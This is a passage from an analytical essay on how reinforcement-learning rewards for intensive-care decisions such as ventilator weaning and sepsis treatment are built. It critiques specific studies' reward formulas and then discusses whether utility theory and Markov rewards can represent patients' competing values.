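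With the sign corrected, the formula makes surviving instead of dying worth 2 points, and moving from the worst possible severity score to the best worth 1. In the invented example, one extra death per 100 patients lowers the average reward by 0.02 points. Extubating today would make up for that loss if patients' final severity scores were lower by an average of just 2% of the scale.

Discounting shifts the balance further towards the severity score. Kondrup and colleagues tried several discount factors and chose 0.75. A 72-hour episode has 18 four-hour steps, so at the first step the survival reward is multiplied by 0.75¹⁷, which leaves less than 1% of it, while an immediate change in severity counts in full. Although the stated aim was to maximise 90-day survival, the reward for early decisions depends mostly on the next day's vital signs and blood tests.

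The researchers then evaluated the policies on survival alone. DeepVent scored 0.743, a version without the severity term scored 0.729, and the doctors scored 0.502. Values that high are impossible over 72 hours with a discount factor of 0.75, so the evaluation almost certainly used less discounting than the training.

In their weaning system, Prasad and colleagues left survival out. Their reward has seven constants, C₁ to C₇:

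- C₁ sets the points for vital signs within their normal ranges, and C₂ the penalty when a reading changes by more than 20% from one step to the next;
- C₃ is the reward for coming off the ventilator, and C₄ the reward for each further step off it;
- C₅ is the penalty for each oxygen or pressure criterion that an extubated patient fails to meet;
- C₆, a negative number, is the cost of each further step on the ventilator;
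- C₇ is the penalty for going back on.

They also kept only admissions in which the patient left hospital alive, reasoning that deaths in hospital mostly have causes other than weaning. That is often true, but extubating too early can contribute to a death. The remaining records include no extubations that ended in death, so the worst result a program can learn about from them is reintubation.

The constants determine how many ventilated days count as much as one reintubation. Each ten-minute step off the ventilator instead of on it gains C₄ − C₆. A failed extubation subtracts C₇, but the second extubation adds C₃ again, so the net loss is C₇ − C₃. In the invented example, waiting adds about 20 ventilated days for each reintubation it avoids, and 20 days contain 2,880 steps. Leaving out discounting and vital signs, this reward favours waiting only if C₇ − C₃ is more than 2,880 times C₄ −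 C₆. If C₃ is clearly larger than C₇, the program can gain points by taking the tube out, putting it back and taking it out again.

### A reward built on ventilator-free days

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, argue that mortality alone is a poor measure of ventilation because so much else affects it. Their system recommends six ventilator settings every hour, and they trained and tested it on the records of 12,572 patients. The hourly reward is

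r = r_range + r_time + r_vfd.

The first term is the weighted share of seven measurements that are within a safe range, from 0 to 1. The second is always −1, so a patient with every measurement in range scores 0 on the two together and anyone else scores below 0. The third is w × (ventilator-free days / 28), where w is a weight the researchers choose. (Some trials use a 30-day window.)

The weights within the first term add up to 12. Blood pressure and heart rate each get 1, while blood acidity, carbon dioxide and three measures of oxygen each get 2. The oxygen measures tend to move together, so a patient short of oxygen can lose 6 points, while a patient whose only problem is dangerously low blood pressure loses 1. A clinician who agreed to each weight separately might still object to low oxygen counting six times as much as low blood pressure.

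For patients who die within the window, Yousuf and colleagues replace the usual zero with the number of days between extubation and death, to distinguish patients who came off the ventilator before dying from those who died on it. If a patient is reintubated, they count only the days up to the reintubation.

| Patient | Usual score | Score in IntelliLung |
|---|---|---|
| Comes off on day 10 and survives | 18 | 18 |
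| Comes off on day 5, dies on day 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Comes off on day 4, goes back on day 6, comes off for good on day 12 and survives | 16 or 18 | 2 for the first period |
| Dies on the ventilator | 0 | 0 |

The patient who dies on day 25 scores higher than the one who survives after ten days on the ventilator. The patient who dies arguably should get some credit, since 20 days of breathing off the ventilator, and perhaps talking, are worth more than none. But the score gives death no weight beyond the days lost before day 28. IntelliLung doesn't control when patients are extubated, so it can't raise its score by extubating dying patients, as a weaning program could.

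Yousuf and colleagues give the third term every hour, because giving it once at the end either swamped the other terms or hardly affected early decisions. Hourly rewards can favor longer ventilation. For a survivor ventilated for T days, this term totals 24T × w(28 − T)/28 before discounting, which rises until T reaches 14. The total is about 82w for four days and 168w for fourteen. Yousuf and colleagues argue that the term doesn't favor long ventilation because the hourly amount shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches 28 days, but the total also depends on the number of hours.

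The other two terms have to outweigh this effect. They seem to have done so in the study, where longer episodes had lower estimated values (a correlation of −0.33), but a larger w could reverse that.

The study also compared this reward with one that kept the same hourly reward for safe ranges but added +100 for survival and −100 for death. With the survival reward, the program's estimates of how well an episode was going had almost no correlation with the share of measurements in range (0.04). With ventilator-free days, the correlation was 0.37. The large reward at the end of the episode had outweighed the hourly one. These correlations describe how the program values episodes in old records and are not evidence that patients would do better.

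### What the rewards leave out

| Outcome | AI Clinician | DeepVent | Prasad and colleagues | Yousuf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Yes, to 90 days | Yes, to 90 days | No | Partly, through lost days |
| Time on the ventilator | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reintubation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vital signs or blood tests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia | No | No | No | No |
| Comfort | No | No | No | No |
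| Ability to communicate | No | No | No | No |
| Independence after discharge | No | No | No | No |

The last three rows are empty mainly because hospital databases contain little information about what those rows cover. The American database that Prasad and colleagues used, MIMIC-III, holds bedside measurements, drugs, laboratory results, staff notes, diagnoses and billing codes. Machines record heart rate many times a day but not whether a patient managed to ask for water.

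Researchers also tend to leave out poorly recorded measures. Kondrup and colleagues removed one blood test from their severity score because too many values were missing. That is reasonable for a blood test, but a reward built this way will contain what hospitals measure often.

Life after discharge is even harder to measure, because intensive care records usually end when the patient leaves. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) wanted to include quality of life but lacked the data, so they used length of stay in intensive care instead. They also included where the patient went after hospital, which gives some indication of independence. Length of stay is a weak substitute for quality of life because two patients can each stay ten days, one awake and talking to relatives, the other sedated and later unable to live alone. Zhao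 points out that rewarding short stays can also reward discharging people too early.

A reward can also leave out something that the records contain. The program that Prasad and colleagues trained receives a patient's level of consciousness and chooses the level of sedation, but no term in its reward refers to either. Two policies that produce the same vital signs and extubation times get the same score, even if one keeps patients awake and the other keeps them deeply sedated. The reward may even favour sedation, because steady vital signs raise the score and sedatives help keep them steady. Sedation is an imperfect measure of comfort, but it was in the records, and the reward could have included it.

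### Changing the weights

Roggeveen and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights matters. They used 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients to Dutch intensive care units and trained programs to choose two ventilator settings (the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths). Their interim reward depended on how well the lungs were exchanging gases, and the final reward depended on death, length of stay and discharge destination.

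The researchers didn't know how much the interim reward should count relative to the final one, so they tried six weightings, from 0.25 to 8. They trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each, one free to recommend any setting and one limited to small steps from the current setting. Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 (12%) looked good in off-policy evaluation. When the researchers re-evaluated those policies under the other weightings, 9,635 still performed well and the other 44% failed.

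Roggeveen and colleagues note that some failures may reflect overfitting, in which a policy exploits quirks of the data, so the 44% may not be due only to sensitivity to the weights. The test also varied only the balance between gas exchange and the final outcomes. It did not vary the balance between death and length of stay within the final reward, which patients and doctors would be more likely to argue about.

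One model did well under every weighting but was strongly biased against a particular combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure. The team found this bias by looking at the value the model assigned to each action, and considered it enough to rule the model out for clinical use.

They propose the method as a filter, since a policy that performs well under all six weightings is safer to use when nobody knows which weighting is right. They also propose fitting the reward to each patient's priorities, such as survival or quality of life. These two aims can conflict. If one patient would accept almost any treatment for a slightly better chance of survival and another would not, the best policy for each may do badly under the other's weights, and the filter would then discard both.

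Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, ran a more recent test with simulated patients. The simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in real records, keeps those in which doctors chose the same settings, and uses what happened next to predict the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen. The default reward adds points for vital signs in range and subtracts them for abrupt changes and for each hour that passes. It adds 10 if the patient meets the extubation guidelines for six hours in a row and subtracts 10 if not. It also subtracts 10 for an action that doctors never took in similar cases.

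They trained seven algorithms with this reward and four variants.

| Variant | Main effect |
|---|---|
| No penalty for abrupt changes in settings | Slightly better results for some algorithms |
| No rewards for vital signs along the way | Faster readiness for extubation |
| No reward for readiness | More varied actions |
| Readiness reward raised from 10 to 100 | Faster readiness for several algorithms, but more anomalous actions and fewer patients meeting the guidelines |

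The last variant raised the readiness reward to 100 but left the penalty for unfamiliar actions at 10. This made the penalty ten times smaller relative to the reward, although nobody had decided that unfamiliar treatment mattered less. The algorithms then took more risks. In some cases patients became ready about an hour sooner, but fewer patients became ready.

With the default reward, most of the algorithms looked far better than a policy imitating the doctors. Among the sickest simulated patients in the main test, 92–95% met the guidelines under these algorithms, compared with 39% under the imitation policy. But meeting the guidelines only means that a patient's measurements stay in the target range for six hours. It doesn't guarantee that the patient then survives or stays off the ventilator, and none of the five rewards includes either outcome.

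Chang and Kuo also excluded patients with orders against resuscitation or intubation. This exclusion makes technical sense because treatment for these patients follows different rules, but it also removes the people whose preferences about life-sustaining treatment are most clearly recorded.

### Adding safety to the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's reward changed too. Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) explains that a safety review had found nothing in the system that explicitly prevented obviously dangerous recommendations, such as giving more fluid to a patient who already had too much or leaving very low blood pressure untreated. The team's doctors picked out extreme underdosing and overdosing, and the researchers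 added penalties for both and retrained the program.

The new version made fewer unsafe recommendations than the original or the human doctors, and its estimated patient survival remained high. So a policy can have high estimated survival and still give advice that doctors consider clearly dangerous, at least when the estimate comes from old records with few examples of the danger.

A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. A program will still recommend a dangerous dose if it estimates that the dose will gain more reward than the penalty takes away. Zhao therefore argues that hard clinical exclusions should not be expressed only as large negative rewards. The alternative is to remove the action from the list of options, which works when doctors can specify the danger precisely. Both approaches require judgement, which is easy for extreme overdoses but not for most of the trade-offs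 in the invented example.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Writing these formulas by hand takes time, and researchers have begun to hand the job to language models. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, describe a system called medR that gives a language model statistics about a hospital dataset and asks it to select the important measurements. Clinicians check the selection. The model then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code, all of the form

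R = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λC(action).

Φ is a score for the patient's physical condition, γ is the discount factor, C is a penalty for intensive treatment, and λ is the weight on that penalty. The score gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks over time to discourage long stays.

Most of the first part cancels when the program sums it over a stay. Each step adds the score for the next state and the following step subtracts it, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) remains. If two stays have equal length and start and end in the same condition, a week of stability in the middle earns no more than a week of crises, except through the cost of treatment.

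To choose among the candidates, Xu and colleagues score each one on how well it tracks patient outcomes, how far it avoids relying on old data and how well it favours efficient treatment. They discard any candidate that another matches or beats on all three, then take the one closest to an ideal point. The outcome measure adds 1 for survival to the share of the stay during which an organ failure score remained close to its starting value. A patient who dies after an entirely steady stay therefore gets 1, the same as a patient who survives an entirely unsteady one. Under the formula as printed, a patient whose organ failure improves a lot also loses points, because any large change from the starting value counts as unsteady.

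medR's evaluation scored policies using a reward written by another language model. For ventilation, policies trained with medR's rewards did better, scoring about −18 to −19, compared with −31 for a policy trained on survival alone and −57 for the doctors. For dialysis, the better of two medR versions scored about the same as survival alone (−34.7 and −35.0, with wide margins of error). But a policy trained on survival was likely to do worse on this score because the score was made largely of other things. Many policies also did worse when Roggeveen and colleagues changed the weights.

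medR automates a good deal of tedious work, and its candidates may well be better than a formula written in an afternoon. It doesn't remove the value choices. The researchers decided what the three criteria would be, that survival would count as much as a whole stay of steady organ function, and how to pick a winner. The language model made other choices when it set weights inside the code, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these may carry biases from its training data or from the wording of the prompt.

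Researchers also differed on which deaths to count. Kondrup and colleagues counted deaths up to 90 days so that the program would account for later complications. For their survival-only comparison, Xu and colleagues counted deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, arguing that penalizing a program for a death 60 days later might wrongly teach it that discharging a stable patient was a mistake. Both arguments about learning are reasonable, but a reward that stops at discharge leaves out later deaths, which still matter to the patient.

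*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead uses clinical notes to compare courses of treatment. This approach is related to learning from clinicians' decisions, which a later section covers.

### The price of a question

Some newer systems are language models that question a simulated patient or search a record before recommending anything. Their rewards have to price information as well as outcomes. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on three invented tasks: reviewing prescription refills, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. The reward was

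R = U(condition, action) − 0.03 × number of questions,

where U is a table of values that the researchers wrote by hand. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. A question is worth asking only if it improves the expected value of the decision by more than 0.03.

In the pain task, the best possible strategy asks about 3.9 questions per case. Training on this reward raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but cut the number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8. On high-risk cases, the score fell from 0.160 to 0.098, though only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the drop could be due to chance. The refill task, which had seven high-risk cases, showed the same pattern. Training a model that had already learned from good examples raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its high-risk score from 0.195 to 0.032. Skipping questions gains a little on every case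 and loses a lot on a few, so the average can still rise.

Murphy and Saenz then added a bonus during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the pain task, the average rose to 0.313 and the high-risk score was about where it had started. In the dosing task, the size of the bonus largely determined how many questions the model asked. It asked 1.2 with a bonus weight of 0.03, 2.7 with 0.1 and 4.1 with 0.2, while the best strategy asks about 2.8. They could tell that a weight of 0.1 was about right because they had invented the patients and could calculate the best strategy exactly, which nobody can do for real patients.

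The bonus makes the program better at pursuing the values in U, but it can't show whether those values are right. Murphy and Saenz describe the table as a design choice for the experiment, and the simulation doesn't include patient preferences or disagreement among clinicians.

### Sensitivity as a main result

Most studies report a policy trained on one reward and, if they vary the reward at all, do so only as a secondary check. Zhao argues that varying the reward should be a primary analysis, because the weights in a composite reward contain judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, then "the study has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Zhao thinks this still applies when language models write the reward code. Fluent code can hide a disagreement, so each term should be traceable to something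 a stakeholder asked for.

Zhao recommends that every study list the components of its reward, their scale and timing, and who chose them, and that it vary the weights that matter most. Rhee adds that researchers should test what the reward measures as well as how much each part counts. In the stroke registry, a model with no information about treatment accounted for about 70% of the variation in the reward.

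For the invented example, such an analysis fits on one line. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for each day a survivor spends on the ventilator, L for each death and R for each reintubation. Per 100 patients, extubating today saves 164 ventilated days (79 × 4 = 316 instead of 80 × 6 = 480) but adds one death and eight reintubations. It scores higher if

L + 8R < 164.

With L = 100, a reintubation penalty of 5 leads to extubation today and a penalty of 10 leads to waiting. Reporting the inequality is more useful than reporting either recommendation because readers can use their own numbers.

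This kind of analysis can still give false reassurance, because it varies only the weights already in the reward. Suppose a team sets L = 150 and R = 10. The left side is 230 and the right side is 164, so waiting scores higher. If the team lowers both penalties by 20%, the left side falls to 184 and waiting still scores higher, so the result looks robust. But the reward omits speech, and extubating today gives survivors 154 more days of speech in total during the first ten days (79 × 6 = 474 instead of 80 × 4 = 320). If a day of speech is worth half as much as a day off the ventilator, including it raises the right side to 241, and extubating today scores higher even with the original penalties.

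## Can one number represent several goods at all?

The inequality L + 8R < 164 lets readers supply their own penalties for a death and a reintubation, but it takes for granted that they have penalties to supply. Someone who objects that a life and a day of speech don't belong on one scale might mean any of three things:

- No correct weights exist, so any number a team writes down is arbitrary, at least within some range.
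- Correct weights exist, but nobody knows what they are.
- A correct score for a whole course of treatment exists, but no sum of step-by-step rewards reproduces it.

People often confuse these claims, but they call for different responses. If the weights are merely unknown, better surveys could help. If the problem is adding up rewards across steps, a fuller description of the patient or a different kind of algorithm could help. If there are no correct weights, none of these methods would produce them.

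### The case for one number

The main argument for a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person who compares gambles as well as certain outcomes, as nearly every treatment decision requires. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain its four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer.
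- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B still prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, each outcome can be given a score, called a utility, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The scale's zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature, but the preferences determine everything else.

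Continuity also suggests a way to measure the score. Suppose a patient finds three more weeks on the ventilator, followed by recovery, as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of immediate recovery and a 5% chance of death. If death scores 0 and immediate recovery 100, the three weeks score 95, so 21 days on the ventilator lower the score by 5 points. If every day lowers it equally, a death lowers it as much as 420 days do. Then L = 420, far above 164, so judged on those outcomes, this patient should wait.

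The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can be led into a series of trades that loses them money, known as a money pump (*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025)). Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money.

Independence is more contested. Suppose a patient prefers certain survival with lasting weakness to an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of death. If every chance of survival is divided by four, the same patient prefers a 20% chance of full recovery to a 25% chance of survival with weakness. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of death mixed in, so the switch violates independence, yet many people find both choices natural. The economist Maurice Allais made this kind of pattern famous.

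Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals can satisfy the axioms even when their behaviour doesn't. This answer works for someone who has misjudged the odds, but it is less convincing for a patient who understands them, thinks it over and still puts extra value on certainty.

### A single score need not be a weighted sum

Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), describes what form the score can take when outcomes have several parts. The simplest form is a weighted sum, but it requires a further condition, which can be tested with a pair of coin tosses.

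Suppose two gambles each give a patient a 50% chance of being able to speak and a 50% chance of being able to walk. In the first, the patient either keeps both abilities or loses both. In the second, the patient keeps exactly one. A weighted sum ranks the two gambles equally, but a patient who dreads losing both abilities will prefer the second.

A more general formula for two parts is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

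where u₁ and u₂ score each part from 0 to 1. It applies if the patient's attitude to gambles on speech doesn't depend on whether they can walk, and vice versa. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.6, either ability alone scores 0.6 and both together score 1. The all-or-nothing toss averages 0.5 and the other averages 0.6. This patient has a single, consistent score that no weighted sum reproduces. QALYs aren't a simple sum of length and quality of life either, because they multiply one by the other.

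An objection to adding up separate points for death, speech and comfort may therefore be sound without being an objection to a single number.

### From one score to a reward at each step

A utility scores a whole course of treatment, while a reinforcement learning program usually receives points along the way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such points. Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly when this is true.

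The four axioms alone guarantee that a suitable reward exists. After each step, the program receives the amount by which that step changed the utility of everything so far, and these amounts add up to the utility of the whole course. But each amount may depend on the patient's entire history, which a program may not be able to store.

Most algorithms use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. For such a reward to exist, preferences must also meet a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step in front of two possible futures. The difference in value between the futures must then change by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step. This gives

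u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future),

which is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Clinical preferences can easily violate this axiom. Suppose a patient's first reintubation subtracts 10 points, a second subtracts 30, and a ventilated day always subtracts 1. If two futures differ by one reintubation, adding an earlier reintubation to both widens the gap between them from 10 points to 30. If they differ by one ventilated day, the same addition leaves the gap at 1, so no single factor fits both cases. The remedy is to include the number of earlier intubations in the state, as Prasad and colleagues did, so that the reward can penalize the second reintubation more.

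*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the result also depends on how one derives preferences between policies from preferences between outcomes. It adds that, historically, people have used rewards more because they are easy to compute with than because of how much they can express. Their wide use is therefore weak evidence that they can express what patients care about.

### Goals that need a memory

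Several of the best-known limits of Markov rewards have the same cause as the reintubation example. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) discusses an environment with two situations and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each situation. In a clinical version, a patient should have one breathing trial a day, in the morning or the evening. Having no trial delays weaning, and having two exhausts the patient.

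Suppose a morning trial earns a points, an evening trial earns b points, and skipping a trial earns none. For both single-trial plans to be best, a and b must be equal. Adding a second trial must not raise the score, so neither can be positive. Skipping both trials must not score higher than doing one, so neither can be negative. Both must therefore be zero, which makes all four plans tie.

Miura proposes a reward with several components and a minimum for each. Here, one component would require at least one trial a day and another at most one. Miura proves that such a reward can separate any set of acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that none of the policies involves chance and that no acceptable policy has exactly the same effects as an unacceptable one. A simpler fix in this example is to record in the state whether the patient had a trial in the morning, so that an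 ordinary reward can favor an evening trial only if there was no morning trial.

Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Suppose a patient would rather have ten certain days on the ventilator than an even chance of two or 16, although the gamble averages nine. A reward of −1 per day favours the gamble. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no Markov reward can reproduce a risk-averse version of a given total across every conceivable course of events if the discount factor is at least 0.5. They allow an exception for some environments where the current state reveals how it was reached. If the state includes the day number and the reward for day n is −n, ten days total −55 and the gamble averages −69.5, so the reward favours the certain ten days.

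Goals with different discount factors cause a less obvious difficulty. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates it with someone choosing each day between work and play. The same numbers can describe a ventilated patient choosing between rest and breathing exercises. A day of rest gives 0.5 points of comfort, which lose half their value with each day of delay. A day of exercise gives 0.3 points towards recovery, which lose only a tenth of their value per day.

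| Plan | Total value, seen from today |
|---|---|
| Rest every day | 1.00 |
| Exercise every day | 3.00 |
| Rest today, then exercise every day | 3.20 |
| Rest for two days, then exercise every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to rest today and start exercising tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the patient rests again and ends up following the plan with the lowest value.

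Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine such goals consistently in general unless their discount factors are equal. Adding one number per goal to the state solves this problem. If those numbers carry forward each goal's own discounting, comfort counts for half as much on the second day as on the first, and recovery for 90% as much. Exercising from then on is worth 2.70 and resting one more day first is worth 2.68, so the patient keeps to the plan.

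This matters for systems such as DeepVent, which applied one discount factor of 0.75 to both short-term severity and 90-day survival. A team might reasonably want to discount early changes in vital signs steeply and survival hardly at all. Adding the two terms and choosing a compromise discount cannot achieve this, though other methods can.

Extra memory doesn't help with every goal. Some goals depend on what could happen, even if it never does. For example, a hospital may want to extubate only when someone who could put the tube back is on the unit, even if the patient turns out not to need reintubation. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but in general no single reward works in every environment. A reward written for a hospital with an anaesthetist on site all night may lead to bad decisions in a hospital without one.

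### Strict priorities and caps

Some people would put survival first and count comfort only when options offer equal survival. This is a strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering because it works like alphabetical order. The philosopher James Griffin calls it "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. The method Serpa and colleagues described is close to a strict priority for whole groups, because it compares ventilation time only if deaths are lower.

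A strict priority breaks the continuity axiom. If death is worse than any amount of discomfort, no risk of death is small enough to accept in order to spare a patient a month on the ventilator. A very large penalty for death only approximates a strict priority. If the penalty equals that of one million days on the ventilator, the program would still accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to spare a patient two of those days.

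But probably few people want a strict priority once they see what it involves. Two treatments almost never have exactly the same predicted mortality, so comfort and speech would hardly ever count. A patient would have to accept another month on the machine to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

Griffin also describes a weaker form, "discontinuity", in which one good takes priority only once there is enough of another. A patient might insist on adequate pain relief and then want every available chance of survival. Discontinuity is more plausible in clinical practice, though someone has to decide how much relief is adequate.

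Caps are a more common way to limit trade-offs, and they can break independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which the invented choice can illustrate. Suppose a unit wants the shortest ventilation that keeps reintubations to at most 10 per 100 patients. Waiting leads to 10 reintubations per 100, which meets the cap, and extubating today leads to 18, which exceeds it, so the unit waits.

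Now suppose the borderline patients make up only half of the unit, and the other half have two reintubations per 100 whatever the unit decides. If the unit extubates the borderline patients today, the overall rate is (18 + 2)/2 = 10 per 100. This meets the cap and shortens ventilation, so the unit now chooses to extubate them today. Their treatment has changed only because of who else is on the unit.

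Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several separate rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. A Markov reward therefore cannot represent strict priority among goals, judging a policy by its worst-scoring goal, counting how many targets it meets, or maximising one goal subject to a minimum on another, except in special cases where the extra goals make no difference.

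The result is about ranking *all* policies. For any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it the best. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones correctly. The full ranking matters less for a small problem that a computer can solve exactly. A team could often adjust a reintubation penalty until the best policy just meets the reintubation cap, but would need to readjust it when the mix of patients changed.

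More expressive alternatives have drawbacks too. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and finds none that can express everything the others can and is also straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

### A compromise that no weights select

Weighted sums also have trouble with compromises. Suppose three treatment plans have these scores, on scales from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best:

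| Plan | Survival | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for survival | 1 | 0 |
| Everything for comfort | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each plan is worse than each of the others on either survival or comfort. If survival has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the first plan scores w, the second 1 − w, and the compromise 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4. Since w and 1 − w add to 1, one of them is at least 0.5, so the compromise never wins. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that this happens when an option lies in a dent (a concave region) in the frontier of best available trade-offs. A compromise scoring 0.6 on both would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

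A defender of weighted sums can reply that the compromise should be rejected because it is worse than tossing a coin between the first two plans. The coin toss gives an average result of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise's (0.4, 0.4) on both counts.

Whether this works depends on what the averages describe. If a hospital is counting bed-days or courses of antibiotics, the total is what matters, so a mixture of policies with a better average is the better choice. The same may be true for one patient over many days, if a comfortable day makes up for an uncomfortable one.

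But if the scores describe what each patient goes through, no patient gets (0.5, 0.5). Half get no comfort, and the other half get the worst survival score. A family that asked for a tolerable balance is unlikely to be satisfied that another patient got the comfort their relative did not.

Multi-attribute utility can express that concern. If the team multiplies the two scores for each patient, the compromise gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while both extreme plans get 0, so the coin toss between them also averages 0. This score satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and selects the compromise. If the team instead averaged each score over the coin toss before multiplying, the coin toss would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and win. The example is therefore an argument against weighted sums and against averaging each outcome before combining them, but not against using one number.

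### When neither option is better

The more radical claim is that a patient can know every relevant fact and still have no correct weights for the different goods. *The Specification Trap* (2025) defends this claim by drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the paper argues, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

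That conclusion doesn't follow from a variety of values alone. Chang points out in *Introduction* that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang adds that two values may lack a common unit even though people can easily rank particular examples of them. For instance, people can judge that a day's sore throat is better than death without a unit of comfort. Showing that completeness fails requires particular options that people can't rank.

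Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they aren't equal.

Suppose a well-informed patient in the invented choice finds neither extubating today nor waiting better. The team then finds a way to give them one extra hour of speech after extubation today. The patient prefers this to the original plan to extubate today, but still can't say it's better than waiting. If the two original options had been equally good, the extra hour should have made extubating today better than waiting.

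The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several explanations of such cases:

- One option is better, or they are equal, but the patient can't tell which.
- "Better" is vague, as "bald" is, and the case falls in the grey area.
- The options are incomparable, and nothing positive is true about how they compare.
- The options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

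The first explanation again implies that the weights exist but are unknown. The second allows a range of weights, with no fact about which is right. John Broome has argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but his argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) defends the fourth. Chang's best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that calling them equal seems wrong. Yet Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from the bad one up to Michelangelo. A small improvement in one respect shouldn't make comparison impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

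The argument has some force, but it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Many small steps that each look harmless can lead to a false conclusion. Parity would also be hard to build into a reward. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that even giving each option a range of values, instead of a single number, can't represent parity.

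Refusing to compare can also be part of valuing something. Raz imagines someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. The offer insults them, because part of being a companion is not treating companionship as something with a price. Raz doesn't think companionship has strict priority over money, as it would if it were worth more than any amount. Relatives who refuse to say how many days on a ventilator are as bad as one death may be refusing for the same kind of reason. If so, a researcher who records their refusal as an infinite penalty for death misreads them. But the team can't work out from a refusal whether to remove the breathing tube.

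One can still choose sensibly without a complete ranking. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. When options are incommensurable, only the second is always possible. But a patient who chooses this way could switch from one plan to a slightly worse version of the other, then to a slightly worse version of the first. Each switch would be permissible, yet the patient would end up clearly worse off than at the start. Broome answers that a person should stick to a choice unless they come to disown it. A weaning team could do the same by recording its plan and asking for a reason before changing it.

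### Does every choice imply a trade-off?

The practical reply is that doctors have to choose anyway. If they extubate today, they act as if L + 8R were below 164, and if they wait, they act as if it were above. Their choice implies an exchange rate even if nobody states it, so the team might as well state it.

This argument is partly right. Refusing to compare the options doesn't postpone the decision, because leaving the tube in during the discussion is itself a choice to wait. A program that has to recommend one option also has to rank the options somehow, and explicit weights are easier to criticise than hidden ones.

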